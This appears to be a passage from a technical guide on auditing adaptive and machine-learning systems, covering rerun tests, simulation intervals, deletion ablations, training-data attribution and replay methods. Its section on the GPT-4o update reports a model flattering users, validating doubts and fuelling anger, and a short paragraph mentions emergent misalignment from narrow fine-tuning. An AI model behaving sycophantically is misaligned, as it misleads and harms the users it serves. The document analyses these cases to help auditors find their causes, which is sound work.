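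The clearest result is for variation in recent walking. For most of the 39 users, the app forecast a larger benefit when their recent walking at that time of day had been steady. One user's forecasts followed this pattern on every usable day, but the same was true in only one of that person's 500 reruns.

The result for location is also far outside what chance produced, and most of the users compared got higher forecasts at home or work. But it covers only 12 users, because the other 79 did not switch between places often enough for a comparison. It would be risky to assume that the same holds for them.

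Engagement had looked promising to the designers, and a few individual graphs seemed to support that view. One user had a score of 0.037, meaning the forecast was almost always higher on less engaged days. About 20 per cent of that user's reruns had scores at least as extreme, even though engagement had no influence in them. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the designers reconsider how they define engagement.

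The engagement count is also lower than nearly all of the simulated counts. If the no-effect model described these users well, the real count should fall somewhere in the middle. The simulated users may differ from the real ones in a way that makes chance patterns more common. This is a reason to check the model, but it doesn't justify using engagement as an input.

The scores compare different moments within a three-day window, and other inputs may also differ between those moments. For example, someone's steps may vary more at the times of day when they are usually out. The reruns keep the same recorded inputs and the fitted effects of location, so these differences affect their scores too. Comparing the real trial with the reruns is therefore much safer than relying on the real trial's scores alone.

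### The same test in Oralytics

Trella and colleagues later applied the same method to the Oralytics trial. All participants shared one rule, so the researchers couldn't count personalised users. Instead, they tested 16 situations, which were the combinations of two values each for time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and app use. For each situation, they simulated the trial 500 times with the effect of a prompt removed in that situation and changed as little as possible in the others.

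They describe three of the situations in detail:

- In the evening, for people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before, the algorithm learned that a prompt helped. The reruns did not reproduce this.
- In the morning, for people who had brushed well, received more prompts and opened the app, it learned that a prompt didn't help. The reruns did not reproduce this either.
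- In the morning, for people who had brushed poorly, received more prompts and not opened the app, the forecast rose steadily through the trial. It looked like learning, but the reruns with no effect were extremely similar.

The model behind these results has a built-in bias because it replaces any negative effect of a prompt on brushing with zero. The no-effect version sets the effect to zero for an average day of the trial. On other days the formula can give small positive or negative effects, and the model keeps only the positive ones. Simulated prompts may therefore help slightly when they should do nothing. This bias strengthens the first finding, because the real forecast rose above reruns that already contained a small benefit, but it weakens the second.

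Trella and colleagues used the same simulator to test whether a separate rule for each person would have worked better. The shared rule averaged 69.7 seconds of brushing and the separate rules averaged 69.4, each with a standard error of about 0.05. The difference is several times larger than its standard error, but the standard error reflects only random variation across the 500 reruns. Enough reruns would shrink it almost to zero, even if the simulator described the participants badly.

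### Intervals for rules that learn

Bandit Simulation for Inference, a method from Praharaj and colleagues, includes the missing uncertainty. It estimates the average result a learning rule would achieve over many deployments. (A "bandit" is a system that learns which of several options works best by trying them.) The auditor estimates each option's results from the log, runs the learning rule thousands of times in a simulator with those estimates, and averages the outcomes. The auditor then calculates how much this average would change if the estimates were slightly wrong.

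A small example shows the calculation. Suppose a log contains 100 random trials of option A, with 60 successes, and 100 of option B, with 40. The rule under evaluation makes three decisions. It tries A once and B once, then repeats whichever succeeded, or tosses a coin if the two results were the same. If a and b are the true success rates, the rule's average success rate is

f(a, b) = [1.5(a + b) + 0.5(a − b)²] / 3

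which is 0.507 for a = 0.6 and b = 0.4. Increasing a by one percentage point raises the average by 0.567 points. Most of this, 0.533 points, comes from the share of decisions that already go to A. The rest arises because A then succeeds more often on its first try, so the rule chooses it more often for the third decision. The corresponding figure for b is 0.433. Each estimated success rate has a standard error of 0.049, so the standard error of the rule's average is

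0.049 × √(0.567² + 0.433²) = 0.035

and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.58. More simulated runs would not make it narrower, because the uncertainty comes from the 200 logged decisions.

Realistic learning rules have no such simple formula, but the auditor can use the simulated runs to calculate both the average and its sensitivity to each estimate. The auditor only needs to be able to run the rule, without knowing how it works. The same calculation gives an interval for the difference between two learning rules.

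If the log itself came from a learning system, the estimates need adaptive weights like those in the previous section, and every option must have kept some minimum probability of being chosen. At the 90 per cent level, the interval with a proven guarantee is then about 1.5 times as wide for three unknown success rates and twice as wide for six unknown quantities. Praharaj and colleagues found that the narrower interval often worked well, but they have no proof for it in this case.

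The method's 90 per cent intervals were tested in simulations with three options, with each experiment repeated 1,000 times. Most experiments had 500 decisions, and the method used 20,000 internal runs for each interval. Its intervals contained the true value about 90 per cent of the time, as they should, but many intervals from standard methods did not. The method's intervals were usually wider than the standard ones, except when the logged decisions came from a fixed rule.

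One experiment simulated responses using three published rates from a phone survey in Uganda, where 63.4 per cent of people took part without an incentive, 76.6 per cent with a promise of airtime and 72.2 per cent with a lottery. From only 250 random assignments, the method gave accurate intervals for a learning rule that had never been used in the survey. This shows that the method works when people respond as they did in the simulation, but it doesn't test whether real people respond that way.

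If the auditor knows only that outcomes have no extreme values, the simulator can draw them from bell curves with the right averages, even if the real outcomes are distributed differently. The resulting error is at most twice the rule's worst-case average loss from not always choosing the best option, and this limit becomes small over time for a rule that learns well. In tests with outcomes that clustered near 0 and 1, the intervals remained reliable even without an allowance for this error. The method doesn't yet cover rules that take a person's circumstances into account, so it can't provide an interval for HeartSteps or Oralytics.

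### Checking the fitted model

All these results depend on the fitted model of how people respond. The HeartSteps model assumes that, for given inputs, a prompt has the same effect throughout the trial. If prompts worked at first and then lost their novelty, the unexplained part of the response would be too high after early prompts and too low after later ones. The reruns would add those errors back at the same moments, even when they sent no prompt, so the "no-effect" data would contain traces of the real effect.

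Holding the inputs fixed is also unrealistic because, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, every input except temperature depends partly on what the app did earlier. Their reruns also used the algorithm as designed, with the corrected step counts, whereas the real app sometimes learned from estimates. For a few users, the formula for the probabilities also changed during the trial. These differences may be small, but the test attributes any gap between the real trial and the reruns to the missing effect.

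Trella and colleagues checked their model by comparing simulated and real brushing. Simulated participants skipped 47.3 per cent of sessions and real ones skipped 47.7 per cent. When they did brush, they averaged 131.2 and 131.5 seconds respectively. These figures are close, but the team had fitted the model to the same data, and the figures describe brushing in general. A model could match them all and still be wrong about the effect of prompts, which the test depends on.

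A better check is to fit the model to the first 60 days and see whether it predicts the difference between prompts and silence in the last 30 days. The auditor can estimate that difference by weighting, which doesn't require a model of people's behaviour. The auditor should also rerun the learner with the fitted effects left in. If the real trial looks unusual even among those reruns, the model is missing something important.

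Adding a known effect to the simulator shows how large an effect must be before the test detects it. Without this step, an auditor can't tell whether an input such as engagement had no influence or too little to detect in 90 days. The auditor can then repeat the test with simulators that make different assumptions. In their later paper on reproducible workflows, Ghosh and colleagues recommend varying the size of effects, the differences between people, the amount of drift and the pattern of missing data. They propose this for choosing an algorithm before launch, but it is just as useful for checking whether an audit's conclusion depends on one particular model.

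A trial with a comparison group can avoid using the fitted model, but it answers a different question. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* reports on StayWell, a programme that sent some participants messages chosen by a learning algorithm and others messages chosen at random. Depression scores fell by an average of 25 per cent across all groups, and the algorithm did no better overall than random selection. Participants with mild depression improved more with the algorithm, but the researchers found this only in an unplanned analysis. An algorithm can therefore learn a real pattern without making a measurable difference to people's health, and the rerun test would not reveal that.

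## Removing data and retraining to find what changed the system

The rerun test can show that an app learned something real about a person, but not which records it learned from. To find out, an auditor can run a deletion ablation, which means removing chosen data, retraining the system, and comparing the two versions. The method is simplest when the training set is fixed, as when a company fine-tunes a language model (trains it further) on stored examples. If a system gathers its own data, a deletion would also have changed what it collected afterwards. The next section covers that case.

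### How to run a deletion test

Suppose a company fine-tunes a customer-service model on 50,000 stored conversations, and the new model grants refunds too often. An auditor suspects the 2,000 conversations that came from one call centre. The test has six steps:

1. Choose the measure in advance. Here it is the percentage of 1,000 test requests for which the model grants a refund.
2. Choose the unit to remove. It can be a single record, a source, a time window such as one week, or a feedback signal such as customers' ratings.
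3. Retrain on all the data several times, with a different random seed each time.
4. Retrain without the unit, again with several seeds and the same settings.
5. Retrain several more times, removing a different random 2,000 conversations each time. These placebo deletions show the effect of losing that much data, whatever its content.
6. Compare the differences between versions with the spread between seeds.

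The results might look like this:

| Training data | Refund rate in five runs (%) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 60, 63, 58, 62, 62 | 61 | 2.0 |
| Without the call centre | 50, 53, 48, 51, 53 | 51 | 2.1 |
| Without a random 2,000 | 59, 62, 57, 61, 61 | 60 | 2.0 |

Removing the call centre's conversations lowered the refund rate by 9 percentage points more than removing random conversations did. The standard error of that difference is 1.3 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 6 to 12. An auditor who trained only one model with the call centre's conversations and one without could have found a gap of between 5 and 15 points.

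The placebo deletions should resemble the real one in everything except the suspected cause. If the call centre's conversations are unusually long, 2,000 random conversations will contain less text, so the auditor should match the amount of text rather than the number of conversations.

Changing only the random seed can reverse a conclusion. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) includes a placebo experiment in which two sound procedures differed only in their seeds. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, a new seed changed which of two algorithms looked better 10.4 per cent of the time. Logistic regression, a simpler method, gave the same result with every seed, so an auditor of such a model can skip repeating the runs with different seeds.

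In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used a placebo deletion on a 7-billion-parameter language model. They fine-tuned it mostly on text that stands in for hazardous biological knowledge, then scored each token by how much it seemed to help the model answer biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top-scoring 10 per cent of tokens raised the model's loss (its prediction error) on those questions by 0.062, while removing a random 10 per cent, the placebo, raised it by 0.003. They don't report how much the results vary between seeds, but the random deletion had so little effect that noise is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

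### One model or the average of many

Averaging over seeds shows how a training procedure responds to its data. A customer who disputes a refund decision is more interested in the one model that made it. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, treat these as separate problems. The error of any prediction f̂ about a retrained model's output f splits into two parts:

average of (f̂ − f)² = (f̂ − average of f)² + variance of f between seeds

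A better prediction method can reduce only the first part. The second disappears if the auditor fixes every source of randomness, including the model's starting values and the order of the data. To do this for a past model, the auditor needs its original seeds. Giving the removed records a weight of zero instead of deleting their rows also helps, because it keeps the other records in their original batches.

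Placebo deletions are still necessary when the seed is fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that many standard training routines are not smooth, meaning that a slight change in a record's weight can affect the finished model erratically. Removing almost any record from such a system's training data may therefore change its behaviour, and only placebo deletions with the same seed would reveal this.

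Comparing averages can also miss an effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) presents a small, constructed regression problem in which removing one data point shifts the average prediction only modestly but makes predictions vary much more between runs. A refund model might likewise keep its average rate of 61 per cent after data is removed, while individual runs range from 30 to 90 per cent. The auditor should therefore compare the whole set of results from each version as well as the averages.

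### Single records and redundant records

The leave-one-out effect of a record is the average measure after training on all the data minus the average after training on everything except that record. This is the most direct definition of what one record did, but the effect is often too small to measure. If the refund rate has a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds and one record changes it by 0.1 points, the auditor would need about 3,200 runs of each version to get a standard error of 0.05. Using the same seeds for both versions can reduce the number of runs if the paired runs stay similar. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of removing 50 individual records from a training set of only 1,024 examples. With 50 paired seeds, this took 2,500 training runs, not counting those on the full set.

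Redundancy is a harder problem because more runs don't solve it. Suppose two conversations both show an agent refunding a late delivery, and either one is enough to teach the model to do the same. Removing only one has no effect because the other remains. An auditor who removed records one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although removing both would eliminate the behaviour.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, handles this case differently. It imagines adding the records in a random order and credits each one with the change it makes on arrival, averaged over all possible orders. For n records and an outcome v, the value of record i is

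φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S of the other records and |S| is the number of records in it. Whichever of A and B arrives first gets all the credit, so each has a value of 0.5. An exact calculation requires 2ⁿ retrainings, as Quirke and colleagues note, which is already more than a million for 20 records. In practice, analysts estimate the values from a sample of orders.

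Random-subset methods train many models, each on a random selection of the records, and fit a regression that predicts the outcome from which records were present. Andrew Ilyas, Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced these regressions in 2022 under the name datamodels. Suppose either of two records, A and B, is enough to teach the model a behaviour, and each run keeps each record with probability 0.5. The model always learns the behaviour when A is present, and learns it half the time when A is absent, because B is present in half of those runs. The regression therefore gives A and B a coefficient of 0.5 each.

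The table compares this case with one in which the model learns the behaviour only if it sees both records.

| | Either record is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect of A | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random-subset coefficient of A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values and the coefficients are identical in the two cases, even though removing A does nothing in one and eliminates the behaviour in the other. They divide credit for the outcome, so an auditor shouldn't read them as predictions of what a deletion would do. To tell the cases apart, the auditor can add a regression term for A and B appearing together. Its coefficient is −1 when either record is enough to produce the behaviour and +1 when the behaviour requires both.

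Random subsets also work less well when the data contains many copies of a record. With ten interchangeable records, a random half of the data almost always contains at least one, and each record's coefficient falls to 1/512, though its Shapley value is still 0.1 because that calculation includes very small sets. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists redundancy among the reasons attribution methods perform worse on language models. The practical remedy is to find near-duplicates first and delete them as a group.

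### Estimating the effect without retraining

Retraining a large model even once can cost too much, so researchers use the model's gradients to estimate the effect of deleting data. A record's gradient shows how the loss on that record would change if each of the model's parameters (its learned numbers) increased slightly.

**Influence functions** estimate how the loss on a test case would change if one of N training records were missing:

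change in test loss ≈ (1/N) × g_test · H⁻¹ g_record

The two g's are the gradients for the test case and the record, and H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. A positive result means that the record was helping. The same calculation without g_test gives the change in the parameters. For example, a model with one parameter that minimises half the squared error on 1, 2, 3 and 6 will set that parameter to their mean, 3. The gradient for the record 6 is −3 and H is 1, so removing that record should change the mean by −3/4, to 2.25. The true answer is 2. The estimate is off because the formula assumes that each record has a tiny weight, and this record is a quarter of the data. With 400 records, the error would be negligible.

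For a neural network, H has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, which makes it too large to compute in full. EK-FAC approximates H by using its structure, while TRAK compresses the gradients with random projections and averages the results over several models.

**Gradient tracing**, or TracIn, avoids H by using copies of the model that the developers saved during training. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, give the formula as

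score = Σ (learning rate at t) × (g_record at t · g_test at t)

where the sum covers the saved copies. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step on the record also reduced the loss on the test case. Shu and colleagues used a version of this score to discard a language model's unhelpful practice attempts during reinforcement learning. For one model, the exact-match score on school mathematics problems rose from 40.3 to 46.1 per cent compared with the standard method. This shows that the scores are useful for choosing data, but a score can be good enough for that and still be a poor estimate of what removing a particular record would do.

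**Differentiating through training** is the most faithful of these approaches. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, works backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how a tiny change in each record's weight would have affected the final result. One pass scores all the records, but for only one behaviour, and it takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. MAGIC also requires a smooth training routine and a run that can be reproduced in full. SOURCE uses less compute by dividing the run into a few segments and approximating each one.

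All of these methods estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' scores. Like leave-one-out tests, they can miss the effect of redundant records, because if each record scores zero, the group's total is also zero.

### Scoring the estimates against real retraining

The standard check on such estimates is the linear datamodeling score. An evaluator removes a random part of the training data, retrains, and records the model's loss on a test case, then repeats this for perhaps 100 to 400 random subsets. The evaluator ranks the subsets by actual loss and by the loss the method predicted, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings. The score is this correlation averaged over many test cases. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. With five subsets, a method that swapped first with second and fourth with fifth would score 0.8.

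Noise between seeds lowers the score even for a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the relationship for ordinary (Pearson) correlations:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

where R is the number of seeds per subset and λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance that the choice of data causes. They estimated λ at 3.43 for a small image classifier, 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 and 0.19 for another language model, BERT. For the image classifier, a perfect method would therefore reach only about 0.48 with one seed per subset and 0.77 with five. Vary and colleagues show that two seeds are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it. This reproduced the usual five-seed score with a half to a fifth as many retrainings.

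The score has two other weaknesses for audits. It depends only on rankings, so a method can score well while getting the size of every effect wrong. It also uses random deletions, which rarely remove every copy of a redundant record, whereas an auditor usually wants to remove a specific group of records.

### What influence functions really estimate

Influence functions often did badly when researchers compared them with retrained neural networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five causes:

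- Retraining starts from scratch, while the formula describes small movements away from the finished model.
- To make H invertible, analysts add a term called damping, which in effect penalises large changes to the parameters.
- Developers usually stop training before the model has fully converged, so retraining also shows the effect of further training.
- The formula assumes that effects are proportional to a record's weight.
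- Software solves the equations only approximately.

The first three accounted for most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions instead estimate, fairly accurately, how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to do worse on one record while keeping its parameters and its other predictions as close as possible to what they were. They call this the proximal Bregman response function. The table gives their rank correlations between influence estimates and three kinds of actual result, for networks that classify handwritten digits.

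| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each network's correlation comes from only 20 deleted records, so the individual correlations are imprecise, but the pattern is clear. In logistic regression, by contrast, influence functions predicted the results of retraining well.

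Mlodozeniec and colleagues later interpreted influence functions more favourably. They proved that, under certain assumptions, these functions approximate the result of differentiating through a long training run, and so give some information about how the whole range of possible models would shift. Influence scores can identify mislabelled examples, but they don't establish that a model would have behaved differently if trained without a particular record. The safest course in an audit is therefore to treat a high score as a reason to test the record.

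### How accurate the newest methods are

Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2, using 400 retrained models and 50 test cases. MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.98, compared with 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar, a method designed for very large training sets. Ilyas and Engstrom had found a similar gap when they removed a random 1 per cent of the data. MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier and 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, while the older methods did no better than guessing on Gemma. Part of the gap arises because the older methods predict the average result over many seeds, but these tests used a single fixed seed.

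MAGIC's accuracy falls as deletions get larger, because its estimate is exact only for tiny changes. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) found that MAGIC scored 0.91 after they removed 1 per cent of an image classifier's data and 0.78 after they removed 5 per cent. On a 92-million-parameter language model, MAGIC scored over 0.99 in both cases.

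Computing time is a more serious limitation when an auditor wants to explain many behaviours. Chen and colleagues tried to cover 500 test cases with 50 backward passes by measuring combinations of cases. Their best method scored 0.34 on the image classifier and 0.39 on the language model, rising to 0.45 and 0.55 with 100 passes. The accurate version is practical for investigating one complaint, but not for screening thousands of outputs.

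For the largest models, researchers have much weaker evidence. In *LoRIF*, Li and colleagues traced the outputs of a 70-billion-parameter model to 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Retraining it repeatedly was infeasible, so they compared their method with an earlier one by training the model for one more step on the examples each ranked highest and checking whether the original output became more likely. The gain was 0.39 per cent for their method and 0.18 per cent for the earlier one. This shows that the examples can push the model towards the output, but not that the model would have behaved differently without them, since thousands of similar examples might have taught it the same thing. Li and colleagues also did not validate the method on full pretraining data, the much larger collection from which a language model first learns, and leave that to future work.

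A sensible compromise is to use the scores to pick out suspect training examples and then retrain the model without them. Quirke and colleagues describe a 2025 study, led by their co-author Louis Jaburi, that used their software this way to investigate emergent misalignment. This occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. A second model graded the outputs for misalignment, and the researchers traced those outputs back to the training data. Retraining without the data responsible reduced the misbehaviour at least as much as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful text.

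### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had to find out which change to its training had caused this. Late on 27 April, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. A later section describes how to test individual lines of a system prompt, which needs no retraining.

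The company first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Engineers had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each might have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably added to the problem because they can favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it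 did so broadly.

This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't report testing it by retraining the model without individual changes. Restoring the old version removed all the changes at once, which confirmed that something in the update was responsible but didn't show which change or changes.

Testing the changes one at a time might not have found the cause either. Suppose, for illustration, that there were three changes, and that any two were enough to cause the problem but no single one was. Adding one change to the old model would not have caused the problem, and removing one from the new model would not have fixed it, because the other two would have remained. To find the cause, engineers would have had to train all eight combinations of changes, which comes to 40 models at five seeds per combination.

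A reward signal is also harder to remove cleanly than a set of records, because removing it gives the remaining signals more relative weight. If sycophancy disappeared after engineers removed the thumbs ratings, the ratings might have rewarded flattery, or they might only have weakened the main signal's influence. To tell which, engineers could replace the ratings with random scores of the same average size and spread. If the sycophancy remained, the main signal's weakened influence would be the more likely cause.

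None of this would have helped without a way to measure sycophancy. Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety evaluations, hands-on checks by experts and a trial with a small number of users, but none of these specifically tested for sycophancy. Some experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the automated results were generally good and the users in the trial seemed to like the model, so the company released it. The sycophantic version could even have scored better in a deletion test that used thumbs-up ratings as its measure.

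## When removing one input would have changed the data that came later

When a system gathers its own data, an auditor who removes an input has to choose between fixed-log replay, which keeps the later data as recorded, and recollection, in which the altered learner gathers new data. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions, and for most real systems only fixed-log replay is easy to carry out.

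### What stays the same and what changes

Rege gives every update a weight, normally 1, and deletes an update by setting its weight to 0. The auditor keeps the prefix, the recorded history up to and including the event that produced the update, and changes only that update's weight. The system learns from an event only after it has happened, so the new weight can't alter the prefix, and the original and altered learners start from the same history.

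If the auditor kept less than the full prefix, the audit would no longer be about this particular event. Keeping the whole log would prevent the later data from changing, which would turn recollection into fixed-log replay.

Recollection gives an average over all the futures that the altered learner might produce, whereas replaying one log gives a single result. To compare the two fairly, the replay result must also be averaged over all the logs that the original learner might have produced after the same prefix.

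### A two-round example

Suppose an app chooses between option 1 and option 0, and p is its chance of choosing option 1. Rege's update rule changes p only after a choice that pays. It works on the log-odds of p, which are ln(p / (1 − p)):

- if option 1 pays, the log-odds rise by η/p
- if option 0 pays, the log-odds fall by η/(1 − p)

Here η is the learning rate. Dividing by the probability of the chosen option gives rarer choices a larger effect, to make up for the app trying them less often.

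In this constructed case, option 1 always pays and option 0 pays 95 per cent of the time. The app starts with p at 0.4736. In round 1 it chooses option 1, which pays, and the update, with a learning rate of 0.05, raises p to 0.5. Round 2 has a learning rate of 2, so a single payment moves p a long way. The auditor deletes the round 1 update, so that p is still 0.4736 at the start of round 2, and then checks p after round 2.

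| What happens in round 2 | Chance with the original learner | Chance with the altered learner | Final p, original | Final p, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1, paid | 0.500 | 0.474 | 0.982 | 0.984 |
| Option 0, paid | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Option 0, not paid | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.500 | 0.474 |

The original learner's final p averages 0.512. Fixed-log replay, which combines the altered learner's results with the original learner's chances, gives 0.513. Recollection, which uses the altered learner's own chances, gives 0.488. The replay therefore implies that learning from a rewarded choice of option 1 made the app very slightly less inclined towards that option, while recollection shows that it made the app more inclined towards it, by 2.4 percentage points.

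The replay result is odd but correct if the recorded choices are held fixed. The altered learner enters round 2 with a lower p, and the update rule divides by p, so a rewarded choice of option 1 raises the log-odds of option 1 by 4.22 instead of 4, which more than makes up for the lower starting point. A rewarded choice of option 0 lowers the same log-odds by 3.80 instead of 4. More importantly, the replay leaves out the fact that the altered learner is less likely to choose option 1 in round 2, and the choice in that round largely determines where p ends up.

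An auditor of a real system would usually have one log. In this example, 97.5 per cent of logs show a payment in round 2, and replaying any of those would point in the wrong direction.

### Splitting the effect into two parts

The total effect of a deletion is the sum of two parts:

change under recollection = average change under replay + Σ (change in the chance of each future) × (final result in that future)

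For the example, this is 0.0012 − 0.0249 = −0.0237. The deletion lowers the chance of choosing option 1 in round 2 by 0.0264. The altered learner's final p averages 0.984 after option 1 and 0.042 after option 0, a difference of 0.942. Multiplying 0.0264 by 0.942 gives the 0.0249 in the second part.

Rege proves the corresponding formula for very small changes in an update's weight. The second part behaves like a covariance. It is zero if the change doesn't affect which futures are likely, or if every future leads to the same final result. It is large when the change makes some futures more likely and those futures end very differently from the rest.

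In the main text, Rege explains the disagreement about direction with a choice that earned no reward. But under the paper's own update rule, such a choice produces no update, so deleting it would change nothing. The proof in the appendix is sound and uses a rewarded choice. There p starts at 1/4, and a learning rate of (ln 3)/4, or about 0.27, raises it to exactly 1/2. The directions then differ whenever the second learning rate is above 1 and option 0 is rewarded almost as reliably as option 1.

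With the second round from the example above, giving the first update 1 per cent more weight lowers the final p by about 0.0001 under replay and raises it by about 0.0025 under recollection. Deleting the update raises the final p by 0.004 under replay and lowers it by 0.237 under recollection.

### Why more replays don't help

Running more replays is not enough in general to make up for the missing part, even in the best possible case. Rege considers this case, in which the auditor knows how likely every future was under the original learner and can replay the altered learner through all of them.

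The proof uses a very simple system. After a normal first update, the learner's state is 0, and if the auditor deletes the update, the state is −1. In round 2 the environment produces a 1 or a 0, and the learner's final state is a copy of that number. The chance of a 1 is

1 / (1 + e^(−γs))

where s is the learner's state and γ is a fixed property of the environment. With s = 0 this chance is 0.5 whatever γ is, so the original learner's logs look the same in every environment. Replays look the same too, because the altered learner copies the recorded number and ends up exactly where the original did.

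| Environment | Chance of a 1 in the logs | Effect of the deletion under replay | Chance of a 1 after the deletion, under recollection |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2 | 0.5 | None | 0.12 |
| γ = 0 | 0.5 | None | 0.50 |
| γ = −2 | 0.5 | None | 0.88 |

An auditor can't tell from the logs how the environment would respond to a different learner, because the logs contain only one kind of learner. To find out, the auditor needs either an experiment with a changed learner or some knowledge of how the learner influences its data.

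### Recovering the effect by reweighting

The auditor has that knowledge if the learner influences later data only through its actions and the probabilities of those actions are known. A person's later behaviour may depend on everything that has happened so far, including past prompts, as long as the learner's internal values affect it only through the learner's actions. HeartSteps plausibly meets this condition, since its users react to prompts and never see the app's estimates.

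Replay would fail if, for example, staff read the nightly estimates and used them to decide whom to enrol next. Deleting Tuesday's update would then change who joined the trial in a way the log doesn't describe. Rege proves that logs can't be used to determine the effect of removing an input when inputs or outcomes depend on the learner in an unknown way.

When the condition holds, the auditor can proceed as follows:

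1. Replay the altered learner through a log, and note the probability it would have given to each later action.
2. Divide each of these by the logged action probability, and multiply the ratios together to get the log's weight.
3. Multiply the altered learner's final result by that weight.
4. Average over many logs that share the same prefix.

These are ordinary importance weights in which the alternative rule is the same learner without one update. In the two-round example, logs in which the app chose option 1 get a weight of 0.4736/0.5 = 0.947, and the others get 0.5264/0.5 = 1.053. The weighted average is 0.488, which is exactly the recollection result.

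The method also needs overlap, which HeartSteps ensures by keeping the probability of a prompt between 0.1 and 0.8. The auditor must also know the learner's update rule and be able to calculate the final measure. The chance of a prompt on day 90 is easy to calculate, but average steps under the final rule would need a further estimate.

Multiplying weights over a long series usually makes them unusable, but the problem is milder here because deleting one input tends to change the probabilities only slightly. Even if the shift from 0.5 to 0.4736 lasted for all 450 decisions of a 90-day trial, the effective sample size would still be about 29 per cent of the number of logs.

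A harder problem is that the auditor needs many logs with the same prefix, and a deployed system normally has only one. Rege's result is about what an auditor could work out from the full distribution of logs. In the two-round example, a single log in which the app chose option 1 gives an estimate of 0.947 × 0.984 = 0.93, far from the correct 0.488. With 100 logs, the estimated change of −0.024 would have a standard error of about 0.003, which is small enough.

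Auditors can better estimate what the later data would have been without the input by grouping users with similar histories, but only if each user has a separate learner and the groups really are alike. Otherwise they have to fit a model of how people respond and use it to simulate the later data, as Ghosh and colleagues did for HeartSteps. Rege gives an exact calculation for when such a model is available.

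### When replay is close enough

The two-round example depends on an extreme second learning rate, which lets one payment move p from 0.5 to 0.98. If the second rate is 0.05, like the first, deleting the round 1 update lowers the final p by 0.025 under replay and 0.026 under recollection, so an auditor could use either method for most purposes.

Rege proves a general version of this for the two-option learner. Suppose that p always stays between c and 1 − c, and that the learning rate η is the same in every round and no higher than c/(1 − c). If n rounds remain after the altered update and the auditor measures the final p, then for very small changes in the update's weight

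gap between average replay and recollection ≤ n²η² / (16c³)

Halving the learning rate η therefore reduces this limit to a quarter. The direct effect of an update is roughly proportional to η, so the gap becomes negligible compared with that effect when the steps are small enough.

But the number of rounds matters just as much. With p between 0.4 and 0.6 and a learning rate of 0.001, the gap is at most 0.0001 over 10 rounds, while a single update can change p by up to about 0.0006. Over 1,000 rounds the limit is 0.98, which is almost useless to the auditor. Systems that learn in small steps often take many of them, so a low learning rate doesn't by itself justify fixed-log replay. The true gap may be far below the limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

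Truncated recollection is a compromise between average replay and full recollection. The altered learner influences which data arrive for the next L rounds. After that, the data follow the pattern the original learner would have produced, but the altered learner keeps learning from them until the end. Setting L = 0 gives average replay, and setting L to the number of remaining rounds gives full recollection.

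The error comes entirely from the rounds after L. Each adds an amount that depends on how much of the original alteration remains in the learner, how strongly the data respond to it, and how much the final result varies with the data. Suppose the first round after the alteration can contribute at most 0.01 and each subsequent round at most 90 per cent as much as the one before. The rounds after L then contribute at most 0.1 × 0.9^L in total, so 22 rounds are enough to keep the error below 0.01. If the contributions don't shrink, no short window can guarantee a small error.

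Truncation also makes reweighting more practical, because the auditor multiplies the ratios for only L decisions. With the probabilities in the example, the effective sample size after 22 decisions would still be 94 per cent of the number of logs.

### Scoring records within one round

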